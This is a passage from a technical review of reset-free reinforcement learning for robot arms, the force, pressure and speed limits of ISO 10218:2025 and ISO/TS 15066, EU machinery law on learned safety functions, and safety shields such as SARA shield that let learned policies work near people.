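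Forward-backward training also works worst at the start, when the backward policy performs as poorly as the forward one. Undoing a task can strain the parts more than doing it. A connector that clicks into place may need a firm pull to come out, so a force limit chosen for insertion could be wrong for removal.

### Tasks that reset one another

With more than two tasks, the robot can recover from more kinds of failure. In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-fingered hand on a robot arm to turn an object in its palm. While learning, the hand constantly drops the object, and normally a person would have to put it back.

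The researchers instead divided the job into four tasks: pushing the object to the centre of the table, picking it up, flipping it into the palm, and turning it there. Each task had its own policy and reward. At regular intervals, a hand-written chart (the *task graph*) selected the next task based on where the object was. If the hand dropped the object while turning it, the robot went back to practising centring. Early in training, the robot spent most of its time on centring, and as it improved, it reached the later tasks more often.

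The robot trained for about 60 hours without human intervention and learned to turn the object with a success rate of about 70%. In a second experiment, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a hose attachment on the wall, with a success rate of just over 60%. For both experiments, people placed the objects and switched the robot on.

This is strong evidence that a robot can practise difficult contact for days without manual resets, though the result depended on suitable equipment. The researchers built the hand for endurance, and it could run for more than 100 hours on contact-heavy tasks without breaking. A motion-capture system tracked the object the hand turned. To save training time, a script set the arm's position during pick-up, and the fingers stayed still during pipe insertion.

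The method assumes that success at one task leaves the object in a suitable starting position for the next. The designer also has to foresee where failures will leave the object. None of the four tasks retrieves an object from the floor, for example, so something else has to keep it on the table.

### Deciding when to turn back

The methods above recover after something has gone wrong. *Leave no Trace* tries to stop the robot from getting into situations it cannot recover from. It trains a forward policy and a reset policy, and before each forward action, it estimates how well the reset policy could return the robot to its starting state afterwards. The robot carries out the action only if

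Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where s is the current state, a is the proposed action, and Q_min is a threshold that the designer chooses. If a successful reset earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would refuse an action that leaves only a 30% chance of getting back. The reset policy would then take over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an *early abort*.

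As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test and the robot can explore further. Estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers typically trained 20 networks and aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. If the reset policy failed a set number of times in a row, the system requested a manual reset.

All the experiments took place in simulation. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. An arm that pushed a puck eventually performed as well as one that received a manual reset after every attempt, with half as many manual resets. Allowing the reset policy four tries instead of one reduced manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter.

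Early aborts also helped with peg insertion, which the reset policy had to learn. The peg started in the hole, and the forward policy pulled it out until the estimate fell too low. The reset policy therefore practised insertion from very close at first and from further away as it improved. A policy that practised only insertion, with someone removing the peg each time, never learned the task.

Early aborts cannot fully replace the safety rules that researchers usually write by hand for a real arm, although Eysenbach and colleagues present them as an alternative. The estimate that triggers an abort is learned from experience, so the robot cannot learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or something similar, as the researchers acknowledge. In this respect, the estimate is more like SRL-VIC's safety critic than a fixed safety layer.

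A reversible action can still do harm. An arm that hits someone's hand can usually return to its starting position, so the reset policy might well allow the action. A robot could also bend a connector pin, withdraw the connector and register a perfect reset. Cutting a cable to length, on the other hand, is irreversible but may be what the task requires. Early aborts help keep objects within reach, but the robot still needs separate limits on force and position.

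The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of the workspace, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. A real robot must detect from its sensors whether a reset has succeeded, whereas the simulation supplied this information directly.

### What "autonomous" means

Papers use "autonomous" to mean three different things. The robot may judge its own success, so nobody has to label each attempt. It may restore the scene without anyone moving the objects, or it may run with nobody present. A system can do one of these without the others.

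| System | What judged success | What reset the scene | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 grasping arms | Gripper position and camera images | The arm dropped the object back into the bin | Swapped objects, switched on and maintained the robots |
| QT-Opt | Camera images | The arm dropped the object back into the bin | Swapped objects in business hours, absent at night and on weekends |
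| MT-Opt | Image classifier | Motorised bins | Labelled about 5,000 images per task, supported robot operation |
| Hand with linked tasks | Measured object height and orientation | Other learned tasks | Wrote the task graph, placed the objects |
| SERL object relocation | Image classifiers | A second policy | Gave 20 demonstrations, attendance during training not reported |

In MT-Opt, the arms ran as close to around the clock as the researchers could manage, and nobody had to tidy the bins after each attempt. But people still had to label more images whenever the robots reached situations where the classifier was inaccurate.

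Only the last meaning, running with nobody present, directly concerns physical safety. A robot that scores its own attempts or resets its own scene may still have an operator at the stop button or need someone to watch for collisions. QT-Opt gives the clearest statement that nobody was present, for a forgiving task on arms with hard workspace bounds.

### Recent systems that practise on real arms

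Several systems from 2025 and 2026 learn from their own practice but still involve a person. SHaRe-RL and the connector system from Wang and colleagues, both described earlier, use compliant control and motion limits, and an operator can correct the policy during training.

Other recent work gives part of the supervisor's job to AI models. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routines. For a task in which the robot inserts a graphics card into a computer, the reset routine finds the motherboard and slot in camera images, grips the card, and checks the grip with a torque reading. It then pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position along a path planned to avoid collisions. The routines can also detect failures and retry.

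The planner prevents collisions during the carrying motion as long as the cameras have captured the obstacles correctly. But pulling the card out is a contact task, and neither a collision-free path nor a torque reading that confirms the grip limits the force on the slot. An automatic reset therefore needs its own force limit, as the task does.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to run a reset-free practice loop for a general-purpose robot policy. The system favours tasks that the robot has recently done badly. This makes sense for learning, but the robot then spends more time on the movements it controls least well, so fixed limits matter more than they would for a robot repeating a task it has mastered.

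### How often people still step in

Few papers report how often an unattended robot needed help. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this on a low-cost SO-101 arm. One policy placed a cube in a tray, and another took it out. The practice loop is the same as in forward-backward training, but the study did not use reinforcement learning. Both policies learned from demonstrations and stayed fixed during the tests.

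In a first ten-minute session, the robot made 11 attempts, succeeded in six, and needed a person once. Failed attempts took up 56% of the policies' running time. At the end of the session, the gripper twice stopped 1 to 2 cm above the cube without grasping it. The software would have kept retrying indefinitely, at 48 seconds per attempt, because its only rule was to retrieve the cube whenever it was in the tray.

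One intervention in ten minutes is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but a calculation shows how low the rate has to be. If an attempt takes 25 seconds and one in 1,000 leaves the object out of reach, the robot would need help about every seven hours. To have a 95% chance of running through a 60-hour weekend without help, it could lose the object at most about once in 170,000 attempts. Few policies are that reliable, which is why sloped or motorised bins are useful.

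A policy can also be less reliable in repeated practice than in separate tests. The placing policy succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when someone set up each start by hand, but in only 28 of 47 attempts in the later practice sessions. Before the researchers added a scripted return to a home position, it had failed all five attempts in the practice loop because each began wherever the previous one had ended.

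Telrandhe and Sharma then compared two rules over 51 minutes of robot time. Under the first, the robot called for help only when the cube was out of reach, and under the second, it also called after two failures in a row. With the retry limit, the robot needed help twice as often per success and wasted no less time on failures. Most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, not on calls triggered by the limit. The placing policy succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts that directly followed a failure, about its usual rate, so there was little reason to stop it from retrying.

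That result suits a loose cube on a table, where a failed attempt only wastes time. With a jammed connector, each retry loads the same pins again, so a limit on consecutive failures could prevent damage even if the next attempt had a fair chance of success.

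## ISO 10218:2025: limits on force, pressure and speed near people

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets limits to protect people, whereas most of the force limits described so far protect connectors, circuit boards or the arm itself. The 2025 edition covers how close a moving robot may come to a person and how hard it may strike or squeeze them.

The standard applies to workplaces that the public does not normally enter. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) includes laboratories among these, so a university's robot cell can fall within its scope. The standard does not cover homes or medical uses. Its definition of an industrial robot does not specify how the robot must be programmed, so it includes arms trained by reinforcement learning. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

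### One assessment for the whole application

Part 1 is for robot makers. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and the maker has to provide a safe design, protective measures and instructions. Part 2 is for integrators, the firms or departments that turn the robot into a working installation. They assess the risks, plan the layout, choose the safeguards and check that they work.

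Integrators assess the *robot application*, which ISO defines as the robot with its end effector, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be shown to be suitable for work near people. An arm that is harmless when carrying a large box of paper tissues can injure someone when carrying a small hot bolt.

Part 2 now contains most of the requirements for robots working near people that were previously in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066:2016. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committees, lists three ways for people and robots to work together: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. ISO/TS 15066 had a fourth, in which the robot stands still while a person is nearby. Part 2 now lists monitored standstill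 as a safety function.

A safety function is a protective action, such as a stop, and its *performance level* (PL) is a measure of how reliably the control system must carry it out. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The 2011 edition required PL d for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 edition gives each function a default PL, and designers must do a more thorough risk assessment if they want to use a different one.

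| Safety function | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a set value of at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

Part 1 also creates a class for very weak robots, which press with at most 50 N and usually need only PL b. Spread over half a square centimetre, that force produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²), which is below the pain limits for every part of the body. But the class describes the robot without its tool, and a sharp tool such as a needle can exceed those limits by concentrating the force on a much smaller area.

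The performance level rates how reliably a safety function works, not whether its limit is sensible. For example, a PL d speed limit of 2 m/s still allows the arm to hit a person at 2 m/s.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In this mode, the robot may move while a person is nearby, but it has to stop before the two can touch. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

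The example below uses illustrative values for the robot, which moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. The person's speed of 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, is the specification's default when the sensors do not measure it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.05 m |
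| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |

The total distance is about 1.03 m, most of it due to the person's movement. If the robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes equally hard, it needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and the distance grows to 1.78 m. The current rule for integrators is in Annex L of Part 2, which is a binding part of the standard.

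For a learned policy, the calculation of S_r and S_s should assume that the arm is heading for the person at the highest speed the safety functions allow, with the heaviest load and in the posture that takes longest to stop. The arm's present direction is a poor guide because the next command may send it straight at the person.

The mode suits training where people reset the objects by hand. In HIL-SERL's Jenga task, it would have stopped the arm for each manual reset before anyone reached the tower, which would have added some time. It suits HIL-SERL's robustness tests less well, because people forced the grippers open while the robot was working.

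### Power and force limiting

Here the robot may touch people if the force and pressure stay within limits. The limits differ for *quasi-static* contact, which clamps a body part, and *transient* contact, a brief blow from which the body part can recoil.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's force limits and its simple model of the body, which gives each region a stiffness and an effective mass. The specification allows twice as much force in an impact as in clamping for most regions, but not for the skull, forehead and face. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the contact model explained below to a robot with an effective mass of 9 kg, using the clamping limit for the face and skull.

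| Body region | Clamping limit | Limit for a blow | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.25 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.65 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.37 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.20 m/s |
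| Face | 65 N | None | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |

These are the 2016 values. The current ones are in Annex M of Part 2, where an integrator has to check each number before using it. ISO labels that annex informative, meaning it offers guidance but does not itself impose requirements.

#### From force to speed

The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses that collide through a spring. The energy available to compress the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they approach each other and μ is the *reduced mass* of the pair:

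μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. Putting this energy into the impact formula from the section on connectors, F = √(2Ek), gives the highest permissible speed for a force limit F and a stiffness k:

v = F/√(μk)

For a 0.6 kg hand and a 9 kg robot, the reduced mass is μ = 1/(1/0.6 + 1/9) ≈ 0.56 kg. With a contact stiffness k of 75,000 N/m and a force limit F of 280 N, the maximum relative speed v is about 1.36 m/s.

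A robot that is safe for hands at 1.36 m/s is not safe for the rest of the body. In the model, a blow to the chest at that speed produces a force of about 580 N, twice the limit. The permissible speed therefore depends on which parts of the body the arm can reach.

The speed that produces a given force also depends on whether the body part can recoil. If a table holds the hand in place, the calculation uses the arm's full 9 kg instead of the reduced mass of 0.56 kg, and the speed that produces 280 N drops to 0.34 m/s. If the arm keeps pressing, the limit is 140 N, and the force depends on the controller. A clip like SERL's, which limits the steady push to about 10 N, would keep the force well below 140 N if the contact area is broad.

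#### How heavy the robot is

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load, including the tool. An effective mass of 9 kg would fit an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi consider this estimate too conservative, because a higher mass means a lower permitted speed. They calculate the mass from the arm's posture and direction of movement, then use impedance control to make the arm respond to a push as though it were lighter. In simulations with a three-joint arm and a Franka arm, their method allowed higher speeds within the limits than conventional controllers did.

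The gain depends heavily on the body part. Reducing the effective mass from 9 to 3 kg would raise the permitted speed from 0.65 to 1.06 m/s for the chest, but only from 1.36 to 1.45 m/s for a hand, because the hand's small mass largely determines the limit.

In the model, a blow to the hand peaks after about four milliseconds, or four cycles of a 1,000 Hz controller, which leaves software little time to make the arm feel lighter. Anyone who raises the speed because the impedance controller makes the arm feel lighter is also relying on that controller to protect people, so it should meet the reliability requirements of a safety function.

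The standard estimate of effective mass can be too low. When an almost straight arm moves along its own length, its effective mass in that direction can rise far above half its moving mass. For a very heavy robot, the speed limit for the chest tends towards 0.28 m/s, less than half the value in the table. An engineer who programs the path can avoid postures that raise the effective mass, but a learned policy may find unusual postures, as when a simulated arm opened a door with its elbow pointing straight up.

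#### Why a sharp tool breaks the limit

The force limits assume a broad contact. IBF Solutions notes that force is usually the limiting factor for the arm itself and for padded surfaces, while pressure is for sharp edges on tools and workpieces. In ISO/TS 15066, the pressure limits for clamping a hand range from 190 N/cm² on the back of the hand to 300 N/cm² on a fingertip, and a blow is allowed up to twice those pressures.

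The pressure limit for a blow to the back of the hand is therefore 380 N/cm². A force of 280 N stays within that limit only if it is spread over at least 0.74 cm², about the area of a small shirt button. If the gripper is holding a metal bracket whose edge touches the skin over 5 mm by 0.5 mm, the force at the same 1.36 m/s is still 280 N, but the pressure is 11,200 N/cm², nearly 30 times the limit.

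The force from this edge would have to stay below 9.5 N to meet the pressure limit, which in the model means a speed of about 46 mm/s. The connector policy in the first section moves at up to 50 mm/s along an axis. If the edge trapped the hand against a table, SERL's steady 10 N would produce a pressure of 400 N/cm², twice the clamping limit. These figures are rough, because a thin edge sinks into skin more easily than the flat contact the model assumes, but they show that a force cap low enough for a circuit board can still be too high for a hand.

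Rounding the edge, covering it, or carrying the part with the edge facing inwards is usually better than moving the arm very slowly. A policy that chooses its own grasps may pick the part up with the edge facing outwards, so the assessment has to allow for the worst orientation in which the gripper can hold the part.

### Where the limits came from and how engineers test them

The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 cm square with rounded edges, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. ISO/TS 15066 sets each limit at the 75th percentile of the results. The force limits came from a review of earlier literature and are meant to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise. The doubling for a blow was estimated from studies other than the Mainz experiments.

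One objection to basing limits on the onset of pain is that they are too strict, since pain begins far below the level of injury and the limits make robots slow. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's work addresses this slowness by changing the robot while keeping the limits. The best reply to the objection is that someone may work beside the robot every day for years, and regular bruising would be unacceptable even if the robot never broke a bone.

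Others may find the limits too lenient. About three-quarters of the pain thresholds that the researchers measured were at or below the limit (the 75th percentile), so many people will feel some pain from contact that complies. The volunteers were healthy adults, and results from a probe with rounded edges are a poor guide to the pain a connector pin would cause. The limits are a ceiling for contact that remains after the integrator has tried to prevent it, and a designer may choose lower values. This defence is convincing for an occasional bump, but less so for an arm in training, which may bump into things hundreds of times a day.

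ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* is a draft for machines in general. It sorts contacts into five groups by type and frequency, and limits energy as well as force and pressure. The limit for the mildest group of blows is 0.18 joules per square centimetre. The blow to the hand at 1.36 m/s carries about 0.52 joules, so it would have to be spread over roughly 3 cm² to meet this limit, if the draft uses the same measure of energy as the contact model. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, and its numbers may still change.

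Calculated forces need checking on the real robot. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023) covers the types and locations of contact, the measuring instrument and its calibration. Such an instrument typically has a spring as stiff as the body region it represents, a soft cover in place of skin, a force sensor, and a film that records the pressure distribution. The integrator drives the robot into the instrument at each place where contact with a person is foreseeable.

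With a fixed program, the integrator can find the worst points along the path. A robot running a learned policy may move gently during the test but hit harder later, after further training or when an unfamiliar object is present. It is therefore better to test with scripted motions at the highest speed and force that the safety functions permit. The result then holds for any policy, as long as the tool, load and possible contact points are no worse than in the test.

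### Motions that nobody has reviewed

Certified safety functions are well suited to learning robots because they need no information about the policy. Unlike SERL's clip or LeRobot's workspace boxes, they monitor the arm separately from the learning software.

The right settings still depend on which parts of the body the robot could hit or clamp. Suppose the safety controller holds a 9 kg robot to 250 mm/s, the standard's maximum for reduced speed. The contact model then gives a peak force of about 51 N for a free hand and 107 N for the chest, both well within the limits. But a blow to the face would reach 118 N, which exceeds the limit of 65 N. A hand lying on the table would take about 205 N, which is acceptable for a moment but not if the arm keeps pressing. The integrator would also need to limit the clamping force and keep the tool away from head height with certified position limits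 or the cell layout.

Some learned skills, such as HIL-SERL's Jenga whipping, need more speed than this, and a robot that practises them probably belongs behind a fence.

Limits on speed, force and position do not cover everything a risk assessment has to consider. ISO's definition of an application includes the task program and the workpieces, so the assessment depends on the integrator knowing what the robot will do and which objects it will handle. While a policy is training, the task program changes many times an hour. Even at a permitted speed, the robot may drop a heavy part on someone's foot, grip a live cable, or trap a hand between its elbow and a shelf.

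Picking up a different object also changes the quantities that the safety functions rely on. If the controller monitors the gripper's speed and the robot picks up a 30 cm rod, the rod's far end may move much faster than the gripper. The rod adds to the robot's effective mass and may have a sharp tip. Part 2 has requirements for setting the monitored tool point and the payload, but these requirements help only if someone knows what the robot is holding.

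The integrator can assess a range of behaviour instead of a single program. This means listing the objects, tools and layouts the robot may encounter, assuming that the policy will eventually make every motion the safety functions allow, and showing that none of these motions would cause unacceptable harm. Further training within that range would then need no new assessment, but a new gripper or a new kind of part would. The assumption is pessimistic, but it fits the standard's requirement to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, because almost any permitted motion is foreseeable when a robot explores at random.

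The drawback is that the robot has to move at the speed that is safe for the worst case, even when nobody is near. Shields such as SARA, described in the next section, reduce this slowdown by recalculating the permitted motion as people move.

### European law on safety functions that learn

In the European Union, machines that follow a standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers once the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 this status on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive. The directive and its list of standards lapse on 20 January 2027, so the presumption will end after four and a half months unless the Commission lists both parts again under the new law.

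That law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Some older documents give 14 January, which was a mistake in the original text. The EU corrected it within days, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The regulation requires an independent body to assess products in six categories. Two of these involve machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The other is machinery with such a system built in, where the body has to assess only that system.

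Whether a robot arm falls into either category therefore depends on what its learned software does. If a policy chooses the motions and a conventional safety controller limits speed and force, the policy performs no safety function and does not by itself put the arm in either category. A neural network that detects people and slows the robot down does perform a safety function, as would a learned safety critic like SRL-VIC's if the maker relied on it to protect people.

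The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification firm, reads it broadly enough to include a model that learned before delivery and has not changed since. A maker could dispute this, because the term more naturally describes a system that keeps changing. But a maker who wants to sell a robot with a learned person detector would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

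According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade association CEMA, the regulation also requires the risk assessment of a self-evolving machine to cover its behaviour after sale, in particular the space it will move in and the tasks it will perform. The machine also has to store data each time safety software makes a decision. The maker of a robot that continues to train at the customer's site would have to set the boundaries of later learning before delivery, much as in the approach described above.

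In July 2026, the EU changed how its AI Act applies to machinery. High-risk AI systems in machinery would have fallen directly under the Act, but the amending regulation instead instructs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for these requirements exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record explaining why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) presents the change as a reorganisation that spares manufacturers a double assessment, and notes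 that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full. It acknowledges that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Under the same amending regulation, the AI Act's requirements for AI in products it still covers directly also start on 2 August 2028. Machinery has therefore not fallen behind those products, which weakens the complaint about timing. The worry about content is more serious, because nobody yet knows how closely the Commission's requirements will follow the Act.

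### Adoption in the United States

The American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. ANSI, the national standards body, describes it as a full adoption of both ISO parts that replaces the 2012 edition. Its limits and its rules for collaborative applications are therefore the same as in the ISO text. New Equipment Digest's *New ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 U.S. Standard Updates Safety Rules for Industrial Robots* (2025) reported its release that September.

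The United States has since added its own third part. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that ISO's standards do not set requirements for users, so American experts wrote this part with Canadian colleagues. Part 3 covers companies that operate robot cells. The user of a learning robot may retrain the policy, add objects or change the gripper. ISO recognises that a user can also act as an integrator, and a factory that makes such changes may have to reassess the application as an integrator would.

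## SARA shield and ContactRL: learned policies that touch people

SARA shield, from Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues in Munich, checks an arm's next movement many times a second against everywhere nearby people could reach, so the arm doesn't always have to keep to the speed limit set for the worst case. ContactRL, from the University of Glasgow, trains a policy to touch a person's hand gently and adds a cap on the gripper's kinetic energy. The main evidence for SARA shield is a proof, while ContactRL's is a test of 360 handovers from people's palms.

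### A stop always in reserve

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built an early version for a simulated six-joint arm on a table where a person was working. The policy chose new joint positions five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second. Each check works as follows:

1. The shield plans the motion that the policy asked for, called the *intended trajectory*.
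2. It takes only the next 4 ms of that motion and adds a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path, called the *failsafe trajectory*.
3. It computes everywhere that each part of the person's body could be before the arm has stopped, and everywhere that each link of the arm will pass.
4. If the two regions never overlap, the arm carries out the 4 ms. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed a check.

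The third step is *reachability analysis*. It uses only the person's measured position, the measurement error and a top speed, which was 2 m/s in this version, without guessing what the person will do. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand could be anywhere within 40 cm of its measured position, plus the error. The code encloses limbs and robot links in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), so the overlap test takes only half a millisecond on average.

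The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stop will be available afterwards. It can therefore always make a verified stop, whatever the policy outputs, even during the first random movements of training.

Frequent checks by the shield let the arm work closer to people. A hand can travel 40 cm during one 200 ms action, so a shield that checked only once per action would have to keep that much extra clearance. Checking every 4 ms reduces the extra clearance to 8 mm.

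This version guarantees only that the arm is standing still when a person touches it. In one experiment, about 10% of the shielded policy's episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stopped arm. The person's movements were a recording and could not react to the arm.

### From 5 mm/s to energy limits

A robot that always stops before contact cannot take an object from someone's hand. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of eight simulated tasks for training arms alongside people, therefore includes a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. Contact at that speed is painless, but the arm can take ten seconds to cover the last 5 cm.

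SARA shield replaces the fixed speed with an energy limit. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, allow contact as long as the arm's kinetic energy stays below a threshold for the body part it might touch. Since kinetic energy is ½mv², the highest permitted speed is

v = √(2E/m)

An effective mass of 4 kg reaches the 0.5 J kinetic energy threshold at √(2 × 0.5/4) = 0.5 m/s, a hundred times the earlier contact speed.

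*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of contact-safety rules, shows that the permitted speed changes with posture and direction of motion because the effective mass does. SARA shield counts all the kinetic energy that could act at a given link, so it does not need the direction.

The table lists some of the shield's thresholds and the speeds they would permit for an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for their arm in one test.

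| Body part and striking surface | Limit if clamped | Speed | Limit if free to recoil | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Hand, edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Chest, blunt | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Chest, edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.2 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Face, edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

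At 250 mm/s, the ISO standard's maximum for reduced speed, this arm would have 0.13 J of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for clamping a hand with an edge.

The thresholds allow a wedge to strike a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt surface, because they come from different kinds of evidence. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, whereas the wedge limit comes from skin-injury experiments that used animal dew claws in place of human hands. A permitted blow from a wedge could therefore hurt much more than one from a rounded link, and a cautious designer would use the lower value for both.

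However, the rule is stricter than necessary for blunt contact with a free hand. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* criticises the assumption that the body absorbs all of the robot's energy. In the ISO contact model from the previous section, a free hand weighing 0.6 kg would absorb only about 12% of this arm's energy, so the arm could move at about 1.4 m/s and still transfer only 0.49 J to the hand.

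#### Free or clamped

The shield treats a possible contact as clamping unless it can rule clamping out. An arm can clamp a hand against a fixed surface, such as a table, or between two of its own links. The shield rules out clamping against the table if the hand cannot reach the table in time, if the gap between arm and table is wider than the hand, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. The last condition covers every point because the far end of a rotating link can move toward the table while its nearest point moves away.

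The shield adds up the thicknesses of body parts that might be touching, because two stacked hands need a wider gap than one hand. It takes the thicknesses from the 95th percentile of published body measurements, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person is working beside the arm.

### The speed gained, and what the arm hit

Thumm and colleagues tested SARA shield on a Schunk arm that followed a fixed pick-and-place path rather than a learned policy. The shield would treat a learned policy the same way.

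To measure the speed gained, they recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still in the same workspace. They then replayed the recordings in simulation and measured how much of its path the arm covered under different safety rules, compared with an unrestricted arm.

| Safety rule | Share of path covered, blunt tool |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
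| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before a person could reach the arm | 59.2% |
| Slow to 250 mm/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Distinguishing free contact from clamping added ten percentage points. The gain makes sense for sharp tools, whose limits differ widely between the two cases. For blunt tools, the published limits are the same in both cases, so they do not explain why the gain was just as large.

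With a person doing the same tasks beside it, the real arm covered 93.7% of its unrestricted path under SARA shield, compared with 55.9% when it had to stop before contact. It therefore got about two-thirds farther in the same time.

In the measured collisions, the arm hit instruments, not people. In the clamping tests, it struck a force gauge that imitated the stiffness of five body parts. The researchers tested each body part with four tool shapes, five times per combination, and none of the 100 contacts exceeded its limit. SARA shield limits only the initial impact, so the arm used a separate force sensor to react within 100 ms and avoid squeezing.

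In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. That energy was below the limit in all 145 collisions. This is weaker evidence than Thumm and colleagues suggest. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum cannot have received more energy than the arm had, whereas they reason that the arm cannot have had more than the pendulum. If the collisions lost energy, as they suspect happened at higher speeds, the arm may have had more than the swing showed.

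In both tests, the researchers told the shield that a body part was at the point of contact, so the collisions tested the energy calculation and the braking, but not whether the tracking system would detect a real hand in time.

### What shielding does to learning

A shield changes what the policy experiences in training. Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with their shield and one without, for 6,000 episodes each. When the goals were random, the unshielded policy hit the simulated person in about 20% of episodes. It learned slightly faster than the shielded policy, and both ended with a success rate of about 65%.

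The shield made a larger difference when the person stood in the direct path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later, and it never learned to reach the goal. Each collision ended the episode, so the policy had little chance to explore the space beyond the person. The shielded policy could continue after each stop and learned to go round the person.

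However, a shield gives a policy less reason to learn caution. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the shield still intervened in 2.5% of a trained policy's steps, or up to ten times in a 400-step episode. As with He and Deng's clipped gain, the fixed code can make it hard to tell what the policy has learned. Sudden braking is also unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the robot.

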